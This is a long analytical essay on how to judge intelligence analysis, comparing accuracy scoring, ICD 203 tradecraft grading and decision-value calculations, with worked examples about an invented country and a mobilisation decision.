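An accurate forecast helps policymakers only if they understand it as the analyst meant it. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of the Canadian work and found that accuracy suffered substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of words such as "likely".

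In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, so the chiefs' private forecast had a squared error of 0.09. If Kennedy understood "fair" as 60 per cent, the forecast he received had a squared error of 0.36. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes this case, then tests how imprecision affects accuracy using 888,328 numerical forecasts from a government-sponsored tournament. Rounding the numbers to match the agencies' standard verbal terms consistently made them less accurate.

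### Whether the questions were easy

A forecaster can earn a good Brier score by answering easy questions. Someone predicting coin tosses can do no better than 0.25 on average, but someone predicting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace can say one in thirteen every time and average about 0.07 without any insight. That is roughly what the Canadian analysts scored. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about weather forecasters, who have an easier job in Phoenix than in St. Louis.

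They suspect this explains much of the Canadian result. Over half the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were certain or nearly certain, and right. Almost all (96 per cent) looked less than a year ahead, whereas Tetlock's earlier experts had often forecast five years ahead or more. A reader with no secret information might have guessed one of the Canadian examples, that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months.

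The first check is to compare the analysts' score with that of a simple rule. A forecaster who knew the overall base rate of the Canadian events, and stated it every time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' 0.074 is about 69 per cent lower. Unlike the card guesser, whose best possible strategy is to state the base rate, the analysts could improve on it. But this rule is not very demanding. Predicting that things will stay as they are would probably be harder to beat, since most governments survive the next six months.

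Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at the problem again with 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. The forecasts made with near certainty discriminated less well than the others and were no better calibrated, although they should have done best if easy questions explained the good results. The key judgments, which agencies highlight for senior readers, were as accurate as the rest. Even when the researchers treated every uncodable forecast as 50 per cent, the analysts comfortably beat several kinds of guesswork. These results make it unlikely that the analysts owed their scores mainly to easy questions, but they do not show how the analysts would have done on Tetlock's questions.

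A more direct solution is to rate the difficulty of each question. In the 2014 study, experts did this after the events, when hindsight can make an outcome look obvious. Tetlock and Mellers would prefer ratings made beforehand, but they admit that the raters would then have to predict how predictable the world is. Their example is a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without a clash, the question looks easy, even if a nervous junior officer nearly started a fight. In that case, a forecaster who gave a 20 per cent chance of a clash would have understood the situation better than one who gave 1 per cent.

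Raw accuracy figures are therefore a poor basis for comparing offices. Riehle reports that an American review in 2016 found 87 per cent of the intelligence community's judgments about the future accurate, but only about 56 per cent of those from the Office of Naval Intelligence. These percentages alone don't show whether the naval analysts were worse forecasters or had harder questions. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend comparing analysts who work on similar subjects, much as one would not compare the patient survival rates of heart surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons.

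### How often is often enough

Lowenthal (2011) considered "how right, how often, on which issues" a central question about analysis, but thought no batting average could answer it. He wrote that intelligence issues go on, unlike court cases, which end in verdicts. Analysts had successes and failures against the Soviet Union for decades, but had almost no way to tell whether the American containment policy was working until the Soviet Union collapsed.

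He is right that no cutoff score separates good analysis from bad, since even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on coin tosses. But an agency does not need one for most purposes. It can ask whether this year's forecasts beat last year's on similar questions, whether they beat a simple rule, or whether analysts who took a training course do better than those who did not.

Some critics think that judging analysis by its accuracy gets in the way of warning. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, has collected such objections. One is that analysts who wait until they are confident will warn too late, so early, less accurate warnings are more useful. This is a good argument against grading warnings as simply right or wrong, but a much weaker one against grading probabilities, because an analyst can warn early by giving an attack a 15 per cent chance. If about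 15 in 100 such warnings come true, she is well calibrated.

The last part of Lowenthal's question, "on which issues", is harder to answer. The Brier score penalises a missed war and a false alarm of the same size equally, but officials do not. Tetlock and Mellers joke that analysts whose only error was to miss World War III should not expect public acclaim. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 possible wars a 5 per cent chance, and one breaks out. Her score is about 0.012, which looks excellent. If she had given that war a 30 per cent chance, her score would have been almost the same, about 0.007, although a government told 30 per cent might well have mobilised.

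Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that agencies record the priority of each estimate before anyone knows the outcome, so that they can score the most important ones separately. That would stop reviewers from deciding afterwards which questions mattered. But an agency has few high-priority questions a year, so it would need a long time to tell skill from luck.

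## The case for tradecraft

People who favour tradecraft as the standard would not wait for enough outcomes to tell skill from luck. They would judge the work itself.

### Luck, timing and training

Luck can make a sound judgment turn out wrong or a careless one turn out right. Suppose that a careful analyst is right on 80 per cent of hard questions and a careless one on 70 per cent, and that their errors are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it will be the careless one 37 per cent of the time. After ten questions, the careless analyst will have the better record more than one time in five, so a manager who promoted people on such records would often choose the wrong person.

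Under the current version of ICD 203, the US agencies' written standard, analysts should make the most accurate judgments possible "based on the information available and known information gaps" (ODNI, *Analytic Standards*, 2015). An analyst who made every reasonable check and was still deceived by a foreign government has therefore not necessarily fallen short. But she must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce her risk of being wrong.

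This argument is strongest for single, important questions. Luck matters much less over thousands of plain forecasts, like those of the Canadian analysts, and a manager who still blames bad luck for poor results is probably making excuses. The invented figures are also based on the assumption that careful analysts are right more often, which needs separate evidence.

A reviewer can also check an analyst's tradecraft on the day of publication, or before. James Kwoun, a US Army major at the Defense Intelligence Agency, gives a hypothetical example in *The Limits of Intuition* (War on the Rocks). An enemy that used to issue its upgraded tanks only to elite divisions has started giving them to ordinary divisions too. Unaware of this, Army analysts learn that four of the tanks are approaching, conclude that an elite division is on its way, and alarm their commander. They never wrote down their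 assumption that only elite divisions had the tanks. A reviewer could have spotted this gap without knowing which division was coming, and asked for more information.

Faults of this kind are also easier to correct through teaching. Accuracy scores can reveal a general habit, such as underconfidence, but an analyst cannot tell from one wrong forecast what she did wrong. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) describes an experiment by editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images. The editors labelled each correction with the tradecraft standard it served, at first to measure their own effect on quality. They came to think that the labels could also teach analysts, who might accept a correction more readily if they saw the standard behind it.

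A written standard also gives analysts a rule to cite when an official wants a different answer. Under ICD 203, a preference for a particular policy must not influence their judgments. An analyst who thinks one has can complain within her own agency and then to an ombudsman, an official who hears such complaints in confidence. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), Julia Curlee, a former CIA officer who worked at the White House under Presidents Biden and Trump, describes standards, layers of review and ombudsmen as a system the United States built to protect unwelcome analysis.

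### From the CIA's own reviews to ICD 203

The CIA already had a Product Evaluation Staff in the 1980s, Gates told the Senate at his 1991 confirmation hearings. According to Sheen, in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Gates also set standards for the agency's analysts, but they had few guidelines for meeting them, and some participants complained of "wheel-spinning". Doug MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysts from 1993 to 1996, responded with tradecraft standards for the whole analytic directorate. He particularly wanted analysts to pay more attention to the mental difficulties of judging complex issues. Like Gates, he had worked in a policy office and returned with ideas about what officials could use, so the tradecraft reforms of the 1990s were not a return to the detachment of Kent's later years.

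Congress made tradecraft a legal requirement in December 2004, after inquiries into the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee all the intelligence agencies. According to Harvard's Belfer Center (2024), the act required the new director to assign a person or office to ensure that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft. The same person or office had to review finished products regularly and report the findings to Congress and to the agencies' heads of training.

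Bishop counts four tradecraft standards in the act. ODNI expanded them to eight in the first version of ICD 203, in 2007, and to nine in the 2015 revision. Analysts know them by one-word names:

1. Sourcing: describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods.
2. Uncertainty: state how likely the major judgments are, how confident the analysts are in the basis for them, and why.
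3. Distinguishing: separate information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong.
4. Alternatives: assess other plausible explanations or outcomes, and name signs that would make them more likely.
5. Relevance: address what matters to the readers, including threats and "factors affecting opportunities for action".
6. Logic: put the main message first, and support each judgment with evidence and coherent reasoning.
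7. Consistency: explain whether and why a judgment differs from earlier ones.
8. Accuracy: make the most accurate judgments the information allows, and word them clearly enough for someone to check later.
9. Visual: use maps, charts and pictures where they help.

The fifth standard comes surprisingly close to what Kendall wanted in 1949, although it is only one of nine.

### How ODNI and the DIA grade a paper

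ODNI assigned product reviews to its Analytic Integrity and Standards group, which draws a random sample of papers from across the agencies each year. Two graders separately score each paper on each standard as 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent), then discuss their scores until they agree. A third grader reviews the result. Using several graders helps because people scoring alone often disagree.

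The graders work from a 26-page guide, which ODNI has not published. Van Gelder (2019), whose research group studied the guide, writes that graders must also explain their scores in written comments and enter their evaluations in a database. ODNI uses the results to report to Congress and to decide where analysts need more training. It also picks out exemplary papers for others to learn from.

The group normally leaves out the eighth standard, accuracy, because it is so hard to determine, so a paper can get top marks on every graded standard and still be wrong. The guide has no 0-to-3 scale for accuracy, only the labels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how a judgment is worded, not whether it came true. ODNI has tested accuracy when asked. Riehle reports that 45 per cent of the judgments in its 2016 review of the Office of Naval Intelligence were "unclear".

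The guide also has no rule for combining the scores. If they were added, the maximum for the eight graded standards would be 24, and a paper that scored 0 for logic but 3 for everything else would get 21, or 88 per cent. Multiplying the scores would give that paper zero, but it would also give zero to a brilliant paper that scored 0 for its visuals. Van Gelder prefers to set minimum requirements, so that no paper could be rated excellent overall without excellent logic. He does not know whether ODNI calculates totals, but would be surprised if managers did not.

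Under ICD 203, every agency must run its own evaluations as well. The DIA has had a Product Evaluation Board since about 2008. Every six months the board picks papers at random and gives each paper to two working analysts from a different division, who may know little about the subject. They score it separately from 0 to 3, then agree on the scores and explain them in writing. The graders also learn from the process, and the DIA encourages all its analysts to take part at least once in their careers. Managers see the combined results, but individual authors don't receive scores.

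A grader who does not know the subject can check that a paper has a section on alternatives much more easily than he can check that it considers the right ones. For that he has to work out what the right alternatives are, which can be as hard as writing the paper.

Robert Cardillo, then the DIA's head of analysis, said in 2010 that the agency's products were steadily improving against the standards. Bishop makes the same claim for the intelligence community as a whole. Some of this improvement may come from analysts learning what graders look for. The DIA encourages its analysts, from their first draft, to consult a list of desirable characteristics closely based on the standards.

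### Two versions of the same warning

Suppose an analyst writes the following about Karsava, an invented country:

> There may be a coup in Karsava this year. Reporting indicates that army officers are angry about unpaid wages. The president has survived such discontent before, although other outcomes are possible.

Going by the wording of ICD 203, this would probably score 1 on each of the standards for sourcing, uncertainty and alternatives. The analyst mentions reporting but doesn't say who it came from or whether to believe it. She gives a reason for doubt, but "may" could mean a chance of 5 per cent or 60. She admits there are alternatives but doesn't name any.

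A better version is longer:

> A coup attempt in Karsava is unlikely before the end of June. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. It rests mainly on a staff officer who attends the army chief's meetings and has reported reliably for five years. He opposes a coup and may understate support for one. We have no sources among junior officers. We assume that soldiers will receive their back pay in April; if they do not, a coup attempt becomes likely. Junior officers are very unlikely to act without the generals, but if they did, they would endanger the 300 Americans at the southern air base. Cancelled leave in the capital's tank brigade would be a warning sign.

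This would probably score 3 on all three. The reader learns how the main source got his information, how reliable he has been, why he might be biased and what the analysts cannot see. "Unlikely" is one of seven terms that ICD 203 ties to a range of probabilities, here 20 to 45 per cent. The analysts state their confidence in a separate sentence, as the directive requires, so that readers don't confuse it with the chance of a coup. They also give an alternative, its probability, its consequences for the United States and a sign to watch for.

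The scores would be the same whether or not there was a coup. The second version would also be much easier to check for accuracy, because it gives a date and a range of probabilities, while almost nothing could prove the first one wrong. But a grader who sees only the text cannot tell whether the staff officer is as reliable as the analysts claim.

### The standards under pressure in 2025 and 2026

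The nine standards do not seem to have changed in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's earlier technical amendments to ICD 203 strengthened the ombuds's independence and required annual training. The DIA's October 2026 guidance on judging whether an army will keep fighting still directs analysts to follow ICD 203, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*.

ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees when Tulsi Gabbard became director in February 2025, and that August she announced a reorganisation that would leave about 1,300, as Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported. Its Mission Integration directorate, which is responsible for product reviews, took over some of the work of offices she closed. It is unclear whether the grading group lost staff. By October 2026, under a new director, ODNI's head of analysis, Trent Maul, was gaining wider powers,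 according to Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026).

These years also tested the claim that written standards protect analysts. Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former intelligence professionals, and The Daily Signal reports that her accusations included "egregious violations of tradecraft standards". She also closed the group that wrote *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast published every four years. In a fact sheet, ODNI justified the closure partly by claiming that the latest draft violated tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda.

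In early 2026, after a presidential advisory board had reviewed hundreds of reports, the CIA retracted or revised 19 that it said showed bias. It released redacted versions of three. A former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief argued in The Contrarian article *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that the CIA had not made its case. He found that the three reports had clear judgments, cited their sources and did not recommend policies.

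The standards gave this reviewer a basis for disagreeing in public, but they did not stop the CIA from withdrawing the reports. The standards protect analysts only if the people who enforce them are fair. An accuracy record is somewhat harder to misuse, because a director can more easily call an analyst's reasoning biased than deny that a coup took place.

### Whether rules crowd out new ideas

In a 2017 paper for the National Intelligence University, Josh Kerbel asked whether the standards were hurting analysis as much as helping it. He worried that they too often became "the be-all, end-all of what we call analytic quality". In Riehle's summary, Kerbel thought modern analysts have too much information and study complex systems, where the connections matter at least as much as the parts. To understand these systems, analysts need creativity, which by one definition is "about breaking the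 rules".

Suppose an analyst suspects that a drought abroad will raise bread prices in Karsava and turn its conscripts against the president. This might be the year's most valuable idea about the country. But a paper on it would earn no points for originality as such under any of the nine standards, and would probably lose some for thin sourcing, so an analyst who cares about scores might write another competent paper about army wages instead.

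Defenders reply that the standards are not supposed to produce brilliance. Bishop says that both champions and many critics consider them a "necessary, if insufficient" condition of good analysis, because they improve the worst work, if not the best. Kwoun makes the stronger argument that intuition often keeps analysts from having new ideas. He imagines analysts who spent years fighting insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan and see every new conflict in the same terms. Having to set out alternatives would make them look for other explanations. He also distinguishes the standards from how strictly an agency enforces them, and notes that the DIA relaxes enforcement in a crisis.

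The defenders have the better argument about the standards themselves. The standards don't forbid the paper on bread prices, and readers could judge its idea more easily if the analyst set out her assumptions. Kerbel's objection is more convincing against grading. Participants in one of van Gelder's studies thought the method encouraged "box-ticking", in which a tired or bored grader looks for superficial signs of quality. Such a grader would reward a dull paper that had all the right sections. The DIA doesn't score individuals, which probably limits the damage because an analyst with an unusual idea has less to lose.

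Another criticism is that tradecraft concerns the people who write intelligence and not those who use it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares fixing tradecraft to kicking a car's tyres when the problem may be the engine. The fifth standard, relevance, partly answers this, because a grader can check whether a paper discusses matters its readers ought to care about. But the grader cannot tell from the paper alone whether any reader had a decision to make, or whether the paper would have helped.

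## The case for decision value

The main argument for decision value is that governments pay for intelligence to help officials make better decisions. The value of analysis is therefore how much it improves those decisions.

Mattis (2016) argues in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* that better tradecraft may not lead to better decisions. Better methods do not make a paper arrive before the decision, and senior officials have little reason to base a costly policy on an anonymous judgment from an agency that bears no responsibility for the result. His evidence comes from the Obama administration, when the agencies' tradecraft had never been better by their own measures. He thinks the White House still ignored their analysis on several major issues and then blamed them for poor support. He doesn't name the issues, and an administration can ignore good advice for bad reasons.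 But if he is even roughly right, high tradecraft scores do not guarantee better decisions.

### What information is worth

The usual definition of the value of information comes from decision analysis, a method for breaking a choice into options, possible consequences, probabilities and values. Ronald Howard and Howard Raiffa did much to develop it in the 1960s. Barclay, Brown and Kelly call Raiffa's 1968 lectures the first comprehensive treatment of the method in their *Handbook for Decisions Analysis* (1977). *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) includes Howard's paper on the value of information.

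The calculation has two parts. First, work out the expected result of each option using what the official already believes, and take the best. Then do the same for every report she might receive, using the probabilities she would hold after reading it, and average the results according to how likely each report is. The value of the information is the difference:

V = Σ P(r) × max E[u(a) | r] − max E[u(a)]

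Here r is a report, P(r) is the chance of receiving it, a is an option, and E[u(a)] is how well the official expects that option to turn out. "Max" means she picks the best option, and "| r" means she has read the report first. If she would pick the same option after every possible report, V is zero. V cannot be negative for someone deciding alone, because she can always ignore what she reads.

Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked each year. An attack would cost it $30 billion if its army were unprepared. Mobilising costs $2 billion and prevents the whole loss. Without intelligence, doing nothing costs an average of $3 billion a year, so the defence minister mobilises every year. More generally, she should mobilise whenever the chance of attack is above 2/30, or about 6.7 per cent.

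Two intelligence offices, A and B, now offer her forecasts. Both are perfectly calibrated. A puts the chance of attack at 8 per cent in 95 years out of 100 and at 48 per cent in the other five. B puts it at 2 per cent half the time and 18 per cent the other half. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p), so the two averages are:

- A: 0.95 × 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.0824
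- B: 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.0836

A is slightly more accurate, but it is worth nothing to the minister. Both of its figures are above the 6.7 per cent threshold, so she mobilises every year, as she did before. With B, she can leave the army in barracks when the chance is 2 per cent, which brings an average loss of 0.6. This happens half the time, and she still loses 2 in the other years, so B cuts her average loss from 2 to 1.3 and is worth 0.7 a year.

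Now suppose mobilising costs 9, perhaps because it takes workers away from the harvest. The minister should then mobilise only when the probability is above 30 per cent, so without intelligence she never does. B's figures never reach 30 per cent, so B is worth nothing. A occasionally gives a figure of 48 per cent, and the minister mobilises when that happens. Her average cost falls from 3 to 0.95 × 2.4 + 0.05 × 9, or 2.73, which makes A worth 0.27.

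| Cost of mobilising | Mobilise above | Value of A | Value of B | Value of a source that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0 | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| 4.4 | 14.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.56 |
| 9 | 30% | 0.27 | 0 | 2.10 |
| 15 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |

The last column gives what Avriel and Williams (1970) call the expected value of perfect information, which is the most any investigation could be worth. If mobilising costs 2, the minister should not pay more than 1.8 a year for any source.

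The value of a forecast depends on whose decision it informs. An embassy security officer and a president may worry about the same attack, but the officer can respond by cancelling leave, while the president would have to call up the reserves. Because a false alarm would be less disruptive for the officer, the two may be right to prefer different analysts.

The Brier score in effect reflects the decisions of an imaginary group of ministers who all face the same loss, with costs of mobilising spread evenly from zero up to that loss. Averaged over the group, A's forecasts are worth 0.38 per cent of the loss and B's 0.32 per cent. Doubling those figures gives 0.0076 and 0.0064, the margins by which the two offices beat the Brier score of 0.09 for forecasting 10 per cent every year. The same relationship holds for any set of forecasts, so a manager who ranks analysts by Brier score is in effect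 assuming that readers' costs are spread evenly. That is a reasonable guess if she knows nothing about the readers, but a bad one if most of them can prepare for a disaster at little cost, because B would serve them better.

Considering the stakes also settles some arguments that measuring accuracy leaves open. Raising one forecast in 100 from 5 to 30 per cent barely changes an analyst's average Brier score. But if mobilising costs 2 and the loss is 30, the minister will mobilise at the higher figure and not the lower, which saves 28 if the war comes. In a textbook quoted by Friedman and colleagues, Lowenthal asks what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. If mobilising costs 20, the minister's threshold is 67 per cent, so she will mobilise at 7 in 10 but not at 6 in 10.

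### When one source is better for everyone

Some sources are better than others whatever the reader's stakes. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when this happens. He was writing about statistical sampling, but his result applies to any source of information. Under a definition he took from three other mathematicians, one source is more informative than another if a person could do at least as well with it in every possible decision. Blackwell connected this to a simpler property of the sources, which is whether someone with only the first source's reports could imitate the second by adding random noise. Economists now call the noisy version a garbling.

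Suppose a clerk passes on B's figure half the time, at random, and otherwise writes "10 per cent". Nobody could do better with the clerk's version than with B's own. If mobilising costs 2, the clerk's version is worth 0.35, half as much as B's.

In 1951 Blackwell proved that a garbled version of a source is never more useful than the original. He also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as useful as another to everybody, the second must be a garbling of the first, but only for questions with two possible answers, such as attack or no attack. The converse holds in general, though Blackwell did not know this at the time. Kosenko (2021) credits his papers of 1951 and 1953 with establishing the full equivalence.

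QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that, for questions with two possible answers, the more informative source produces probabilities that are more spread out. This is easy to check by comparing the two sources at every possible threshold. Neither A nor B passes, because A's probabilities reach higher and B's reach lower. B is the better source if mobilising costs between 0.6 and 4.4, and A is better between 4.4 and 14.4. Most real sources are probably like this, since each tends to have information the other lacks, so an agency will rarely be able to use Blackwell's result to decide which of two offices to keep.

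Blackwell's theorem is useful for judging what happens to a forecast on its way to the reader. Replacing a number with a word is a form of garbling, so by the theorem no reader can make better decisions with only the word than with the number. Under ICD 203, "very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 per cent, so it could stand for either 8 or 18 per cent. A minister whose threshold for mobilising is 13 per cent needs to know which. Friedman and colleagues describe the usual objection, that numbers give subjective judgments a false air of rigour. If numbers do mislead readers in that way, the word could serve them better, but the problem would then lie in how they read the number.

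### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Meteorologists have debated a similar question and had much better data. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and the weather that follows. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, to people who use the forecast to make decisions.

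In Murphy's scheme, quality is close to accuracy and value is close to decision value, but consistency, meaning that forecasters write what they think, does not quite match any of the three standards for intelligence. The Joint Chiefs' advice on the Bay of Pigs lacked consistency because "a fair chance" hid their real doubts. Consistency is also hard to check because outsiders cannot see what a forecaster thought. Brooks and Doswell (1996) applied Murphy's scheme to a set of weather forecasts but could not assess consistency.

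Murphy reported that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is not linear. If one measures only some aspects of quality, a forecast may even score better while becoming less valuable. A and B are an example, because their strengths lie at opposite ends of the scale, which a single Brier score does not show.

He also held that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and gain it only by influencing users' decisions. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens its argument with this remark. Their institution, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), now routinely measures the value of forecasts to users. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, that value depends on the forecast's false alarms and missed events and on the user's ratio of cost to loss, the same ratio that sets the minister's threshold. The centre compared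 a single forecast of unusual temperatures with an ensemble of 50 and found that the ensemble provided greater value to a wider range of users. This is probably because a single forecast gives everyone the same yes or no, while an ensemble gives a probability that each user can compare with her own threshold. The same reasoning favours putting probabilities in intelligence reports that go to many officials.

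Weather is an unusually easy case, though, because forecasters make the same kind of forecast every day, a road authority knows what gritting costs, and gritting the roads does not change the weather.

### Attempts to apply this to intelligence

The handbook by Barclay and his colleagues, which the Pentagon's research agency sponsored, includes a worked example about intelligence. Tension in Cyprus has led the Joint Chiefs to warn the American commander in Europe that he may have to evacuate civilians at three hours' notice, from Cyprus alone or from Greece and Turkey as well. He can choose high, medium or low readiness. High readiness costs $950,000 to reach and $310,000 a day to maintain. Medium costs $10,285 to reach and $3,350 a day to maintain, and low costs nothing. After adding dollar figures for harms such as the danger to civilians, Barclay and his colleagues find that medium readiness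 has the lowest expected cost, $13 million.

They then add an earlier choice. Before setting the level of readiness, the commander can order a heavy, moderate or light effort to collect intelligence, and each may turn up strong, moderate or weak signs of fighting. Three levels of effort, three kinds of sign, three levels of readiness and three possible evacuation orders make 81 paths, and each path needs a value. The net value of collecting is the expected improvement in the readiness decision minus the cost of collecting.

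An expert finds it easier to judge how likely strong signs would be if an evacuation were coming than how likely an evacuation is once strong signs have appeared. The handbook therefore recommends asking for the first probability and using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate the second.

A diagram of this kind can also show which disagreements matter. If two agencies put the chance of attack at 20 and 40 per cent, and the minister would mobilise at any chance above 6.7 per cent, she does not need them to resolve the difference. The same test applies to new evidence. In another of the handbook's examples, seven pieces of evidence raise an analyst's estimate of the chance that a country intends to develop a nuclear weapons capability from 50 to 76 per cent. This large change has no decision value for an official who would impose sanctions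 at either figure.

The Cyprus example is a teaching exercise that suits the method well, because one commander has three options and every order he might receive is already written down. Nearly forty years later, Maxwell (2015) still concluded that existing ways of valuing information often do not apply to national security intelligence, or do not separate its effects from those of other inputs. Information theory deals with the transmission of symbols and does not measure the value of their meaning. Information economics requires a market price, which secret assessments don't have. Maxwell proposed measuring value near the end of the process from collection to delivery, as a supplement to other measures.

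A National Academies volume recommends other borrowed methods to analysts, including operations research, game theory and signal detection theory, which is about telling real signals from noise. These proposals for better analysis are not a record of what past analysis was worth, and no agency seems to have published one.

### Goals and options nobody wrote down

The formula is hard to use partly because it needs a list of options and a value for every outcome, and officials seldom provide either. Howard and Matheson write that most of the effort in a real decision analysis goes into finding and formulating the right problem and interpreting the results, rather than into computation. Governments may deliberately leave the problem unformulated, since ministers can agree on a policy partly because they have never said what it is for. If an analyst puts the harm of mobilising at 2, and the minister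 privately puts it at 9 because of what it would do to her party, he will send her forecasts from the wrong office.

Lives are especially hard to price. In a paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, Howard imagines offering someone $1,000 to take a pill that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing him. Answers to such offers show how much money that person would want for taking a small risk of death. But Howard thought only that person, or an agent he had chosen, could ethically use the answer. So it is unclear whether the dollar figures in the Cyprus example should have come from the commander or from the civilians he might have had to evacuate.

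An agency could avoid some of this by asking the official, before an estimate arrives, at what probability she would change course. It could then check whether the estimate moved her past that threshold. She might well refuse, since a written threshold would limit her freedom to decide and would be embarrassing if it leaked.

Another difficulty is that good analysis can lead people to think of new options. Suppose that in a year when A's figure is 48 per cent, its analysts explain that the attack would have to come through a single mountain pass. The minister realises that she can block the pass for 1 instead of mobilising for 2. She saves 1 in each of five years out of every 100, so A's value rises from zero to 0.05. The gain comes from the explanation, not the probability, which is roughly what Kendall expected from contingent prediction. Anyone who had valued A in advance using the minister's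 original list of options would have missed this gain.

The list also usually omits the option of waiting. Millner and Heyen (2017) describe an emergency manager who must place supplies before a hurricane arrives on Friday. She makes initial plans from today's forecast, knowing that tomorrow's will be better and may require a costly change. The value of today's forecast therefore depends on later forecasts.

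This can make a large difference. Suppose the minister knows that a perfectly reliable report will arrive next week, and that she could still mobilise then at a cost of 5 instead of 2. With no forecast today she should wait, which costs 0.5 on average. Even if B's figure is 18 per cent, waiting costs 0.9, which is less than the 2 it costs to mobilise now, so B is no longer worth anything. A is now worth 0.02, because she does better to mobilise at once if its figure is 48 per cent. The officials who put off Yugoslavia because the crisis was a year away may have reasoned this way, but their reasoning was good only if acting later would not cost them much more.

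### Many inputs to one decision

Even when the goals and options are settled, it can be impossible to say how much of a decision's success is due to any one paper. Suppose two offices both send the minister B's figures. Either paper alone would be worth 0.7, and the two together are also worth 0.7, because the second adds nothing to the first. An office's value then depends on whether the minister happened to open its paper first.

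Two pieces of intelligence can also be worth more together than separately. An intercepted message in code may reveal for certain whether an attack is coming, but only to someone with the key. Neither is worth anything alone, but together they are worth 1.8. A director who valued each separately and added up the results would conclude that the teams that supplied them were useless.

Officials making real decisions also draw on embassy cables, newspapers, phone calls with foreign leaders and what they already know. Officials who knew Yugoslavia less well than Scowcroft and Eagleburger might have learned more from the 1990 estimate. Its decision value was low partly because its readers were already well informed, and the drafters were not to blame for that.

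Mattis quotes Colin Powell, then secretary of state, telling the Senate in 2004 that he would hold intelligence officers accountable for what they told him was a fact, but not for what they thought most likely to happen, because acting on that was his judgment. This is a fair way to assign blame to analysts, but it would also excuse them from having their forecasts checked, and an official who never checks forecasts cannot know how much weight to give them.

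### When information does harm

Blackwell's result assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the decision-maker knows, but an enemy may react to what the minister knows. She leaves the army in barracks whenever B puts the chance of attack at 2 per cent. Suppose the enemy notices these quiet years and starts to plan for them, until the chance of attack in a quiet year is 10 per cent. B's forecasts, which were perfectly calibrated before she used them, no longer are. Her average loss in a quiet year is now 3, and her overall average is 2.5, which is more than the 2 she lost when she had no intelligence and mobilised every year.

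Once she notices this loss, she can escape it by going back to mobilising every year. In other situations, being able to see more leaves an official worse off even if she understands exactly what is happening.

In a hypothetical case, a general plans to occupy a disputed island at dawn. The island is worth 4 to either side, and each would lose 10 in a war over it. Her rival expects her to go ahead. If he landed during the night, she would not know he was there and would land anyway, starting a war, so he stays away and she gains 4. But if she has a drone that can watch the island in the dark, and her rival knows about it, he lands first because he knows she will see his troops and turn back to avoid a war. She then gains nothing, so the drone leaves her 4 worse off. Promising herself that she will ignore the pictures does not help, because her rival knows that turning back is her best choice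 once she has seen his troops.

The drone could not hurt her in this way if the rival did not know about it, which is one reason to keep a good source secret. But secrecy also reduces the drone's decision value, because its pictures cannot improve the decisions of officials who are not allowed to see them.

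## Whether good tradecraft leads to accurate judgments

If sound tradecraft reliably produced accurate judgments, agencies could rely on tradecraft grades instead of waiting for outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that the US agencies had placed "a massive institutional bet" that it does. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the first version of ICD 203 as ODNI's head of analysis, said that data on thousands of papers showed the agencies getting better. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) ask what "better" means here.

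Researchers have identified three assumptions behind the optimism about ICD 203: that different graders apply the standards consistently, that high grades reflect good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. There is fairly good evidence that graders can agree, but much less evidence that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments.

### Whether graders agree

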